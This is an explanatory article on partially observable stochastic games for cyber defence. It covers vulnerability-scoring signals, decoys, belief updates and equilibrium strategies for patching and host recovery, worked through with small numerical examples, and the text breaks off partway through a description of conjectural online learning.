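# Partially observable stochastic games for cyber deception and patch selection

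## Background: patches, decoys and decisions under hidden information

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of players who act repeatedly in a situation that changes partly by chance and that at least one of them cannot fully see. In cybersecurity, the players are usually a defender, who runs a computer network, and an attacker, who wants to get into it or is already inside. The defender often does not know which machines the attacker controls, and the attacker may not know which machines are real. Researchers use these games to work out where a defender facing an attacker who adapts should put decoys and which software flaws to repair first.

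### Flaws, patches and the routes between machines

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do things the owner never permitted. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the vendor's update that removes the flaw. Until a patch exists, an administrator can sometimes block the exploit with a manual change called a workaround. Publicly known vulnerabilities carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same number.

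A single exploit is seldom enough for an attacker to reach their goal. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which the attacker scouts the network, exploits a flaw, gains higher privileges on the machine, moves to other machines and finally steals data. Moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. An attack graph maps the possible routes by showing which exploits make others possible.

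How much a patch helps depends on the rest of the graph. Suppose an attacker can break into a company's web server through one flaw. From there, the attacker can get into the customer database directly through a second flaw, or use a third to get into a backup machine that holds a password for the same database. Patching only the second flaw achieves little because the route through the backup machine stays open, but patching the web server cuts off both routes.

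Patching everything is hard because administrators have to test patches, installing one can mean taking a service down, and there are so many vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Some of the longer-run growth reflects a change in record-keeping, since more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities and attacks.

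Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at a steady 1.4% or so. Microsoft's October 2026 release contained 1,415 advisories, and attackers had exploited only one of the flaws by then, according to a Cisco Talos count reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). A defender who knew in advance which flaws attackers would use could ignore nearly all the others, but nobody knows this on the day of release, so security teams rank flaws by whatever public signals they have.

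### Three public signals

The oldest of the common signals is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score of 7.0 or more is high and 9.0 or more is critical. NIST, the US standards institute, runs the National Vulnerability Database, and its guide *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database's scores cover only the innate characteristics of a flaw, not whether anyone is attacking it or how much damage it could do in a particular organisation. When a vendor withholds the details, NIST's analysts assume the worst, so a flaw they know nothing about gets a 10.0 whatever its actual severity.

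A CVE can have a CVSS score from the first day if the organisation that files it supplies one. NIST used to add its own score to every CVE, but stopped in April 2026 after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and to flaws in critical software or software that federal agencies use (SecurityWeek, 2026). Other flaws may wait a long time for a second severity score.

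Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* describes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) as a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe exploitation activity against a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A vulnerability needs only a published CVE to receive a score, not a prior attack, and the version released in June 2026 covers all of the more than 318,000 CVEs published so far. The main argument for EPSS is that it reduces workload, since repairing everything with a CVSS score of at least 7.0 would mean acting on more than half of all published vulnerabilities, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. On the firm's own test, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1.0, the new version scored 0.633, a large gain over its predecessor's 0.514, but it still ranks many vulnerabilities too high or too low.

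The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains, contains only flaws for which there is reliable evidence of exploitation, so it provides certainty only after an attack. Under the criteria in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw also needs a CVE identifier and a clear remedy. Scanning for the flaw or publishing demonstration code does not count as exploitation. CISA adds a flaw within 24 hours of receiving the evidence, according to SC Media's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations*. In *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2026) also treat CVSS and EPSS as signals that can guide a decision before there is any evidence of exploitation, and KEV as one that can guide it only afterwards. Rules can combine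 signals, and since June 2026 CISA (2026) has required US federal agencies to weigh KEV status together with exposure, ease of automation and technical impact.

All three signals describe a flaw in general, rather than on a particular network. If a defender suspects that an intruder is already on the web server, the signals don't help predict which machine the intruder will try next.

### Decoys

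A honeypot is a fake host, service or vulnerability that a defender places to mislead or detect an attacker. Defenders also plant fake files and passwords, or return false answers when someone scans the network. The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes the key idea as manipulating what attackers believe so that they make worse decisions. In one model it covers, the defender answers scans with a mixture of true and false results, and success is measured by the attacker's final probability distribution over the system's attributes.

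A decoy can protect real assets by misleading an attacker into spending time on, for example, a fake database instead of the real one. It can also reveal the attacker. Ordinary users have no reason to log in to a machine that does nothing, so a login there is far stronger evidence of an intruder than an odd login on a busy mail server. This evidence is also useful beyond one network. CISA counts an attempted exploit against a honeypot as active exploitation, so a decoy can help put a flaw into the KEV catalog.

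A decoy can do one of these jobs and fail at the other. An attacker who has to connect to a machine to find out that it is fake has already revealed something to the defender, even if the decoy no longer fools them. A very convincing decoy that nobody monitors wastes the attacker's time, but the defender learns nothing from it.

### One decision maker: MDPs and POMDPs

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024), a doctoral thesis on automated defence, builds up its mathematical models one by one and illustrates the problem with a small example. A group of servers sits behind a public gateway. Customers come in through the gateway, and an attacker can too. The defender can leave the gateway open or block it, but blocking it keeps out customers as well as the attacker.

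If the defender can see whether an intruder is inside, the defender's problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model Richard Bellman set out in 1957. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history does not change these probabilities. An MDP also has a discount factor, usually written γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks later payoffs. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 from a breach three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 today. Discounting makes early damage count more than late damage and keeps the total finite when the process has no fixed end.

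The value $V(s)$ of a state is the most that the decision maker can expect to earn from it, in discounted terms. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $f(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The best action maximizes the expression in brackets.

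In an invented example, the open gateway earns 1 per step while no intruder is inside and loses 5 per step while one is. An intruder gets in with probability 0.1 at each step and then stays. Blocking ends the process with a payoff of zero. A defender who sees the intruder blocks at once, so the intruded state is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe state is worth V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 0), which gives V ≈ 5.26. The best strategy is to stay open until the intruder arrives, then block.

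Real defenders see alerts, which customers can also set off. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case. The state is hidden, and the decision maker receives signals whose probabilities depend on it. The decision maker acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given all observations so far. If the defender in the example believes an intruder is inside with probability b, keeping the gateway open for one more step earns (1 − b) − 5b = 1 − 6b on average, so blocking is not worthwhile while b is below 1/6. Waiting can still be better when b is somewhat higher, because the alarm may be false and the gateway would keep earning. Hammar proves that the best strategy for such problems has a threshold. The defender also earns less than 5.26 now, because some blocks will come too late and others will shut out customers needlessly.

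### Adding an opponent

Both models treat the attacker as a fixed probability, 0.1 per step in the example. Hammar calls this unrealistic because attackers adapt to what defenders do. For example, an attacker who learns that three alerts in an hour trigger a block will try to cause only two.

A stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, replaces the fixed probability with a second player. Both players act at each step, and their actions together determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. How good a strategy is now depends on the other player's strategy, so the idea of a best action needs replacing.

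In a simple one-step game, a defender can guard one of two servers, and an attacker picks one to attack. The defender loses 3 if the attacker hits an unguarded database and 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded mail server. An attack on the guarded server does no damage. The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum. If the defender always guards the database, the attacker always attacks the mail server, for a loss of 1. The defender does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. If the defender guards the database three times out of four, the average loss is 0.75 whichever server the attacker picks (3 × ¼ for the database, 1 × ¾ for the mail server). The attacker's matching strategy is to attack the database only one time in four, since the defender usually guards it.

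These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other observes it and responds. Patching policy often works this way. In the game Jiang and colleagues study, defenders commit to a rule for spending a limited repair budget, and the attacker then chooses which exploits to develop. Committing first does not hurt the defender in the two-server example, because an attacker who knows the three-to-one odds but not today's choice still gets only 0.75.

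The zero-sum assumption is open to question because many attackers want money and have costs of their own. In Jiang and colleagues' game, for example, the attacker pays to develop each exploit and the defender gains nothing from that expense, so the game is not zero-sum. Hammar defends the assumption on three grounds: a defender who does not know the attacker's goal may reasonably prepare for the worst; all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, which makes the game easier to solve; and some attackers do want to cause maximum harm, as in the NotPetya attack of 2017. A strategy from a zero-sum model still limits the defender's loss whatever the attacker wants, provided the rest of the model is right, but it may devote too many resources to stopping attacks that no one would find worthwhile.

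A POSG has both complications, the hidden state and the opponent who adapts.

| | Everyone sees the state | Someone does not see the state |
|---|---|---|
| One decision maker | MDP | POMDP |
| Two players | Stochastic game | POSG |

The problems get harder to solve towards the bottom right. The time to solve an MDP grows as a polynomial in the size of its description. POMDPs are PSPACE-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. POSGs in general are harder still in the worst case. Hammar adds that the computation required often grows exponentially with the size of the defender's infrastructure.

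### What to fake and what to fix

The defender in these games mainly chooses which decoys to deploy and which vulnerabilities to patch. Public vulnerability scores are not enough to make either choice, because both depend on what each side believes.

The effect of a decoy depends partly on what the attacker believes. An attacker who thinks half the databases in a network are fake has a reason to probe before striking, even if only one is fake. Probing takes time and may set off an alarm. An attacker who has never considered that there might be decoys strikes without probing. The defender's belief about where the attacker is matters just as much, because a decoy is useless on a route the attacker has already passed.

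Patches work in a similar way. In the earlier example, the best single patch was the one on the web server because it closed both routes to the database, but this is true only while the attacker is still outside. Once the defender thinks the attacker has probably taken the web server, patching it is too late, and the defender has to choose between fixing the flaw in the database and the one in the backup machine. Which to fix first depends on which machine the attacker will target next, and so partly on which flaw the attacker expects to be unpatched.

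## How an attack is written as a partially observable game

Calculating where to put a decoy or which flaw to patch first requires writing down what each player can do, what may happen as a result, and what each player sees. The following small example illustrates these parts with invented numbers.

### The running example

A defender looks after one host, which is either clean or compromised. In each period the attacker either attempts to compromise the host or waits. At the same time the defender either recovers the host, for instance by reinstalling it from a trusted copy, or waits. An attempt on a clean host succeeds with probability 0.2. The defender loses 0.5 for each recovery, which always leaves the host clean, even if the attacker makes an attempt in the same period. The defender loses 1 in each period in which the host is compromised and they do not recover it. Once both actions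 have taken effect, an alert goes off with probability 0.6 if the host is now compromised and 0.1 if it is clean. The discount factor is 0.9. The attacker sees everything that has happened so far, while the defender sees only the alerts and remembers their own actions. Unless stated otherwise, the host starts out clean and both players know it.

The defender's difficulty is knowing when to recover the host. Recovering in every period gives a total loss of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Never recovering is worse. A host that stays compromised for good gives a loss of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so against an attacker who attempts a compromise in every period, the expected loss V from starting with a clean host satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8V + 0.2 × 10), which gives V ≈ 6.4. A defender who could see the host's state would recover it only when it was compromised, and would lose about 0.76. With alerts alone, the smallest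 loss the defender can achieve is between 0.76 and 5, and heuristic search value iteration, an algorithm for games of this type, can find it.

The running example simplifies a game from Hammar and Stadler's *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023). In that game, the attacker decides when to start an intrusion and may later end it. The defender has a limited number of defensive actions and must take them in a fixed order, from the least disruptive up to blocking the gateway for everyone. Each action raises the chance that an intrusion will be stopped, and the game ends when one is. The running example does not end this way, does not limit recoveries, and has an attacker who can fail. In these respects it is closer to a later version in Hammar and Alpcan's *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation*, where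 the defender can recover all the compromised components of a network at once. The defender in that version sees between 0 and 9 alerts per period, averaging about 1.7 while the network is clean and 5.3 otherwise.

### The parts of the game

Horák, in the doctoral thesis *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability*, defines a zero-sum POSG as a list of sets and functions. With the players and the discount factor written in, the list is

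$$G = \langle N, S, A_1, A_2, O_1, O_2, T, R, \gamma, b_0 \rangle$$

| Part | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | The players | Defender (1) and attacker (2) |
| $S$ | The possible states | Clean, compromised |
| $A_1, A_2$ | The actions open to each player | Wait or recover; wait or attempt |
| $O_1, O_2$ | What each player may observe | Alert or no alert; everything so far |
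| $T(o_1, o_2, s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ | The probability of the next state and of each player's observation | Built from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 |
| $R(s, a_1, a_2)$ | Player 1's payoff; player 2 receives $-R$ | −0.5 for recovering, −1 for waiting while compromised, otherwise 0 |
| $\gamma$ | The discount factor | 0.9 |
| $b_0$ | The initial belief | Clean with probability 1 |

The function $T$ gives the joint probability of the next state and the observation. Suppose the host is clean, the attacker tries to compromise it and the defender waits. The host becomes compromised and an alert goes off with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and it becomes compromised without an alert with probability 0.08. The host stays clean but a false alarm goes off with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. In the remaining 0.72 of cases, the host stays clean and there is no alert.

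Horák assumes that the players do not see their payoffs during play. Otherwise, a defender who saw a cost of 1 would know at once that the host was compromised.

The game has no last period, but the loss in the example is at most 1 per period, so losses after the first 50 periods add at most 0.9⁵⁰ × 10, or about 0.05, to the discounted total. Horák uses the fact that this remainder shrinks as more periods are counted to prove that every discounted zero-sum POSG has a value, meaning a single expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can keep player 1 from exceeding.

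In a realistic network, the same parts become very large. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026), the state includes each host's configuration, vulnerabilities and compromise status, the attacker's privileges, and the defences and sensors in place. Each action combines a device with an operation on it, such as running a particular exploit. Even if the state recorded only whether each host was clean or compromised, n hosts would give 2ⁿ states, or more than a million for 20 hosts.

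The game also requires probabilities, which Hammar and Stadler estimated by running attacks on an emulated copy of an organisation's infrastructure and recording the alerts. Their defender observes a weighted total of these alerts, which was more informative about intrusions than the other measurements they considered. The organisation's customers are not players. Hammar explains that they influence the game only through the alert probabilities, because their ordinary use of the services affects what the defender sees. A busy sales week could therefore raise the false alarm rate in the real network without changing the rate in the model.

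### Who cannot see what

Security models differ in which player lacks information, and this largely determines how hard they are to solve.

| Who lacks information | What is hidden, for example | What the players have to track |
|---|---|---|
| The defender | Which hosts an intruder controls | The defender's belief |
| The attacker | Which hosts are decoys | The attacker's belief |
| Both, but all signals are public | Each player's own position | Two beliefs, which both players can calculate |
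| Both, and some signals are private | Positions, and what each player has noticed | Beliefs about the other player's beliefs |

The top two rows are one-sided POSGs, in which an informed player sees the state and an uninformed player sees only signals of it. Hammar and Stadler's defender is uninformed, and *CSLE* (2026), which describes a software platform for automated defence, still uses a game of this type. So does *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025), where the defender keeps changing the system to make it harder to attack. In these games, the defender faces a POMDP if the attacker's strategy is fixed, while the attacker faces an MDP if the defender's is fixed, because the attacker can see the state. Horák also uses one-sided games in which the defender is the informed player, to study how a defender can influence what an intruder believes.

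*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations* (Horák and Bošanský, 2019) describes a game in which each player has a private state, which could be the defender's arrangement of decoys or the attacker's position in the network. In every period, both players see all the signals the game produces about each player's state and action. Each player's state then changes according to their own action and these public signals. Because neither player has private evidence about the other, a player who knows which strategies are in use can calculate exactly what the opponent believes.

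Horák and Bošanský prove that the value of such a game is convex in the belief of the player who maximizes the payoff and concave in the belief of the player who minimizes it. This means that either player does at least as well, on average, when they learn the opponent's state before playing as when they have to guess it.

Networks seldom meet the condition that all signals are public. Alerts normally go to the defender's monitoring system, and an intruder who has not broken into that system never sees them. A less obvious restriction is that one player's action can change the other's private state only through a public signal. In the running example, the attacker would have to notice every recovery. That is plausible, since the attacker loses access to the host, but it would not hold for a defence that works by going unnoticed. Horák and Bošanský tested their method on a patrolling game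 and a version of laser tag.

### Beliefs about beliefs

*CyGym* (2025) presents a simulator for network security games. In these games, only the attacker knows which hosts they have compromised, and neither player sees everything about the devices. Lanier and Vorobeychik use this simulator and give each player separate observations.

Such games are much harder because each player must reason about the other's reasoning, with no natural point at which to stop. Suppose the attacker in the running example can no longer see the alerts. Whether the defender is about to recover the host depends on how suspicious the defender is, which depends on alerts the attacker has missed. The attacker therefore needs a probability distribution over the defender's possible beliefs. Similarly, how much an alert should worry the defender depends on how likely the attacker was to make an attempt, which depends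 on how suspicious the attacker thought the defender was.

*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) separates each player's information into a common part, which everyone has, and a private part. Players have to guess only at the private part, so the difficulty grows with the amount of private information. One exact method is to consider every complete history of actions and observations that the players might have had, but this soon becomes unmanageable. In a four-period version of the example, a plan for the defender must specify an action after each of 15 possible sequences of alerts. With two actions to choose from each time, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 such plans, and with five periods there are more than two billion. Horák notes that an early exact algorithm could handle only about four periods of a trivially small game.

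Lanier and Vorobeychik avoid the problem in their theoretical analysis by assuming that a player can eventually work out the true state from the observations. They can then treat the defender's task as an MDP, but the assumption rules out an intruder who stays hidden, so their error bound has little bearing on the intrusions hardest to detect.

One-sidedness removes the regress in a different way. An attacker who sees the alerts and the defender's past actions can calculate the defender's belief. The defender doesn't have to estimate what the attacker believes about the host, because the attacker knows the host's state. In the running example, the defender's belief is a single number, the probability that the host is compromised. After ten periods the defender could have any of about a million (4¹⁰) records of actions and alerts, but the value of the rest of the game depends only on that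 probability.

The defender calculates the belief with Bayes' rule, using the attacker's strategy as an input. Horák points out that real attackers do not reveal their strategies. The belief is enough to determine the game's value, but a defender who relies on it alone to choose actions may therefore choose badly.

### An attacker who sees everything

This simplification requires assuming that the attacker can read the defender's alerts, which few real intruders can do. Horák argues that it is prudent to assume the worst because the defender rarely knows how much the attacker knows. The attacker may have been inside the system for a long time or have help from an insider. Hammar makes a similar argument and gives the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid as a case where the assumption fits.

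Assuming an all-seeing attacker also makes mathematical sense, because such an attacker can do anything a less informed one can by ignoring the extra information. A strategy that keeps the defender's expected loss to at most 2 against an all-seeing attacker therefore does the same against every less informed one. This guarantee covers only differences in what the attacker knows. The defender may still lose more than 2 if, for example, the model assumes that attempts succeed with probability 0.2 and the true probability is 0.4.

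A defender who plans for an all-seeing attacker may also give up advantages. Horák accepts that some games can be won only by reasoning about what the opponent does not know. Decoys are an obvious example, because an attacker who can see which machines are fake will not be fooled by them. This attacker sees everything except the defender's current action, which the attacker learns only after acting. The defender can still surprise the attacker by moving decoys at random, but cannot benefit from a misunderstanding that lasts for weeks.

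The guarantee also holds only for the uninformed player. When that player is the attacker, the model optimistically assumes that the defender sees all of the attacker's actions and observations. A real defender who misses some of the attacker's actions may get less than the calculated value. Results about deceiving an attacker therefore need more checking against real networks than results about finding a hidden one.

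### Acting at the same time or committing first

In most of these games the players choose their actions simultaneously, but the modeller still has to decide whose action takes effect first. The attacker's action takes effect first in *CyGym* and in the running example, where a recovery therefore undoes an attempt made in the same period. If the order were reversed, the host would be compromised again in the same period after a fifth of recoveries.

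Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, object to simultaneous moves as unrealistic in a contest, and to hidden actions because a player may be able to detect what the other has done. In their game, the defender leads and the attacker follows. The attacker knows how likely the defender is to choose each action, perhaps from long observation, but not which one it has chosen. Both players see both actions at the end of each period, but only the attacker sees the state.

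Committing first matters less in Zheng and colleagues' game than it might seem. If the game lasted only one period, the defender would do as well as with simultaneous moves, as in the earlier example of the two servers. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem.

Making the actions public matters more, because an attacker who goes straight for a database shows that they already hold the web server in front of it. Zheng and colleagues call this information leakage, and it gives the attacker a reason to hold back. They propose that the attacker accept slightly worse results now to reveal less. If the attacker gives up at most ε/(h + 1) in each period, where h is the number of periods, the total loss stays within ε.

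The weak point is Zheng and colleagues' assumption about the defender. Their defender takes account of the alerts and the effects of both actions, but does not consider which states would have made the attacker likely to choose its action. They justify this by saying that the attacker keeps the size of the sacrifice, ε, secret, so the defender cannot easily work out the attacker's strategy. But a defender who sees an attack on the database hardly needs to know ε to suspect that the web server has been compromised. The equilibrium therefore holds for a defender who ignores some of the best evidence available. It also takes a lot of computation to find, since in the worst case the number of separate belief regions the method must handle grows double-exponentially with the number of periods.

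Horák, by contrast, considers public actions a poor fit for security. Each view is right about some actions. A port scan is noisy, while logging in with a stolen password may leave no visible trace. The general POSG can represent both kinds of action because the probabilities in $T$ may depend on the actions as well as the state. An action that always sets off its own distinctive alert is public, and one that never affects the alerts is hidden. Most real actions fall in between, and the modeller can give them intermediate probabilities.

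The zero-sum assumption is harder to adjust. In the running example, it implies that the attacker gains 0.5 whenever the defender needlessly recovers a clean host. That might be accurate for a saboteur, but a thief gains nothing from the recovery.

Zero-sum games also leave out deterrence. Suppose each attempt uses time and tools worth 0.4 to the attacker, the attacker gains 1 for each period in control of the host, and the defender always recovers the host after one period. An attempt then gains the attacker 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 on average, which is less than the 0.4 it uses, so a profit-seeking attacker would choose another target. The zero-sum version leaves out the value of that time and those tools, so quick recovery can limit the damage but never gives the attacker a reason to give up.

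## How a player's belief is updated

Bayes' rule turns each new alert into a revised belief, but only once the defender has assumed something about how the attacker behaves.

### The update formula

Suppose the defender starts a period with belief $b$, takes action $a_1$ and then observes $o$. The attacker's strategy $\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)$ gives the probability of each attacker action in each state. The defender's new belief that the state is $s'$ is

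$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{a_2} b(s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a_1,\pi_2)}$$

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) uses this update. In that paper, $T$ does not include the attacker's observation because the attacker sees everything.

In the running example, alerts depend only on whether the host is compromised at the end of the period, so the defender can update the belief in three steps. The defender predicts the next state from the old belief and the attacker's strategy, multiplies the probability of each possible state by how likely that state was to produce the observation, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for a defender who thinks the host is compromised with probability 0.1, waits, and then gets an alert.

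| | Attacker always attempts | Attacker never attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of compromise | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Compromised, with an alert | 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Clean, with an alert | 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Any alert | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| New belief | 0.168 / 0.24 = 0.7 | 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4 |

The defender loses 0.5 by recovering and 1 by waiting if the host is compromised, so a defender who thinks only about the coming period should recover when the belief is above 0.5. The same alert therefore justifies recovery against the first attacker but not the second.

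A defender who plans further ahead should recover sooner, at a belief of about 0.2 against either attacker, because an intruder left alone goes on doing damage. This defender would recover in both columns of the table. The assumption about the attacker still matters when the initial belief is lower. An alert raises a belief of 0.02 to 0.62 if the defender assumes the attacker always attempts an intrusion, but only to 0.11 if the defender assumes the attacker never does.

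The POMDP update does not include $\pi_2$, because the opponent's behaviour is part of the fixed probabilities in $T$, so each action and observation lead to one new belief. In the game, an alert can raise the defender's belief from 0.1 to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on how often the attacker makes an attempt. To update this belief, the defender needs to know only how the attacker behaves in the current period. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) makes this point for a pursuer chasing an unseen evader, whose plans for later periods do not affect the pursuer's next belief.

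### Which strategy to assume

The attacker's best choice of $\pi_2$ depends on how the defender reacts to alerts, and the defender's best reaction depends on how often the attacker makes attempts. Horák and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, one period at a time. At each belief, they solve a small game in which the players' payoffs are the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next belief. The attacker's equilibrium strategy in that game is the $\pi_2$ used in the update formula.

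In the running example, the defender's best response to an attacker who always attempts is to recover whenever an alert follows a period of waiting. The attacker then has no reason to hold back, since a failed attempt carries no penalty and does not affect the alerts. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium, and the defender's expected loss is about 1.7, compared with 5 for recovering in every period. This defender would hold the table's belief of 0.1 after a single quiet period with a host that was clean at the start, and the correct belief after the alert is then 0.7.

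Other games have less obvious equilibria, and the attacker may have to choose at random. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a version with up to 64 servers. For a single server, the defender has a threshold best response, as in the gateway example. The paper proves that the attacker also has a threshold best response to such a defender, which is to attack a clean server only while the defender's belief that it is compromised is low. This result requires that the attacker always attacks when the defender is certain the server is clean. The attacker waits when this belief is high because attacking a server that the defender is about to recover achieves nothing.

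In this game, the defender loses less by recovering a compromised server than by recovering a clean one. Its expected loss at equilibrium is therefore highest when it is unsure whether the server is compromised, at a belief of about 0.35.

Hammar and colleagues call their solution a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The strategies must be best responses to each other after every possible history, and the defender must calculate beliefs from the attacker's equilibrium strategy. The requirement on beliefs applies only to histories that the attacker's strategy could have produced. If the defender observes something that should be impossible under that strategy, the denominator of the update formula is zero and Bayes' rule does not determine a belief.

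### When the real attacker behaves differently

Suppose the host starts out clean and the defender wrongly assumes that the attacker never makes an attempt. The defender's predicted probability of compromise then stays at zero however many alerts go off, because the defender explains each one as a false alarm. If the attacker in fact makes an attempt in every period, the defender never recovers the host and loses about 6.4.

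The opposite mistake does much less harm. A defender who assumes constant attempts when there are none will recover the host after false alarms, for a total loss of about 0.4. With these numbers, overestimating the attacker is far safer, although this could change if each recovery took an important service offline.

The equilibrium strategy protects the defender from the mistake that would cause a large loss. It limits the defender's expected loss even if the attacker plays badly or knows less than the model assumes. In the running example, that loss is at most 1.7 whatever the attacker does.

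In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy keeps its payoff guarantee even when the attacker departs from equilibrium. Li, Hammar and colleagues (2024) therefore overstate the case for these games when they argue, in *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games*, that strategies computed in advance become irrelevant after such a departure. They are right that the defender gains less than possible from the attacker's mistakes. The defender's belief also stops being an accurate probability, so a security team's dashboard may show a host as "70% likely to be compromised" when the right figure is 40%.

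### What a belief leaves out

The belief is a sufficient statistic for the hidden state, so two defenders with different alert records but the same belief face the same probabilities from then on. For example, a recovery always resets the belief to zero, so earlier alerts no longer matter. This is a standard result for POMDPs, and it carries over to one-sided games because the attacker can calculate the same belief.

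The current belief can replace the history of alerts only if the defender has assumed the right strategy for the attacker, and the discarded alerts are evidence about whether that assumption is right. When the host starts a period clean and the defender waits, an alert follows 20% of the time if the attacker makes an attempt and 10% of the time otherwise. Over 100 such periods, the defender would expect about 20 alerts if the attacker always made an attempt and about 10 if the attacker never did. A defender who keeps only the current belief cannot compare the actual number of alerts with these figures.

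To address this, the defender can keep a second probability distribution, over the strategies the attacker might be using. Suppose the defender in the table at first thinks the two attackers are equally likely. An alert is 24% likely with the attacker who always attempts and 15% likely with the other, so after an alert the probability that the attacker always attempts is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.15), or about 0.62. The probability that the host is compromised is 0.7 with the first attacker and 0.4 with the second. Weighting these by 0.62 and 0.38 gives an overall probability of about 0.58. The same method works for uncertainty about the attacker's goal.

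### Beliefs about many hosts

The number of probabilities in a belief grows as fast as the number of states. For 20 hosts that can each be clean or compromised, the defender has to update 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 independent probabilities after every alert.

Describing the network less precisely can shrink the belief. Hammar and colleagues record only how many of their 64 servers are compromised, which gives 65 states instead of 2⁶⁴. This works because their defender recovers all the servers at once and does not need to know which ones the attacker holds. A count would not help a defender who has to choose one machine to patch.

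Another way is to factor the belief by keeping a separate probability for each host and treating the hosts as independent. Twenty hosts then need only 20 numbers. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) uses a more detailed version to plan recovery after an attack. For each component, the defender keeps one probability to decide which component to recover first and six more to decide what to do there, or 140 numbers for 20 components. The method assumes that recovery on one component progresses independently of recovery on the others.

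Independence is a worse assumption for the intrusion, because attackers move from host to host. Suppose the only way into a database is through a web server, and the defender has not yet recovered either. The defender thinks that both are clean with probability 0.5, that only the web server is compromised with probability 0.2, and that both are compromised with probability 0.3. The factored belief gives a probability of compromise of 0.5 for the web server and 0.3 for the database. It therefore implies a 0.15 probability that only the database is compromised, which is impossible. If an inspection shows that the web server is clean, the database must also be clean, but its factored belief stays at 0.3.

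Factoring the belief discards the links between machines that make lateral movement predictable. It may also weaken a solution method's guarantees. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020) report in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that a compact form of belief let their algorithm handle larger cybersecurity games, but without the proof that its answers are close to optimal.

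### Learning about the attacker during play

Sometimes the defender's whole model is wrong. Hammar and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, which security researchers first took for a version of the Petya ransomware. Many organisations lost time by responding as they would to ransomware, because NotPetya's purpose was to destroy data.

Their method, conjectural online learning, lets the defender revise the model while the game is going on. It appeared in a journal as *Adaptive Security Response Strategies Through Conjectural Online Learning* (2025). The defender starts with a list of conjectures about uncertain features of the game, such as the chance that an attack succeeds or how many steps ahead the attacker plans. Each conjecture has a weight. In every period, the defender

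1. observes the alerts, multiplies each conjecture's weight by the probability it gave to those alerts, and rescales the weights;
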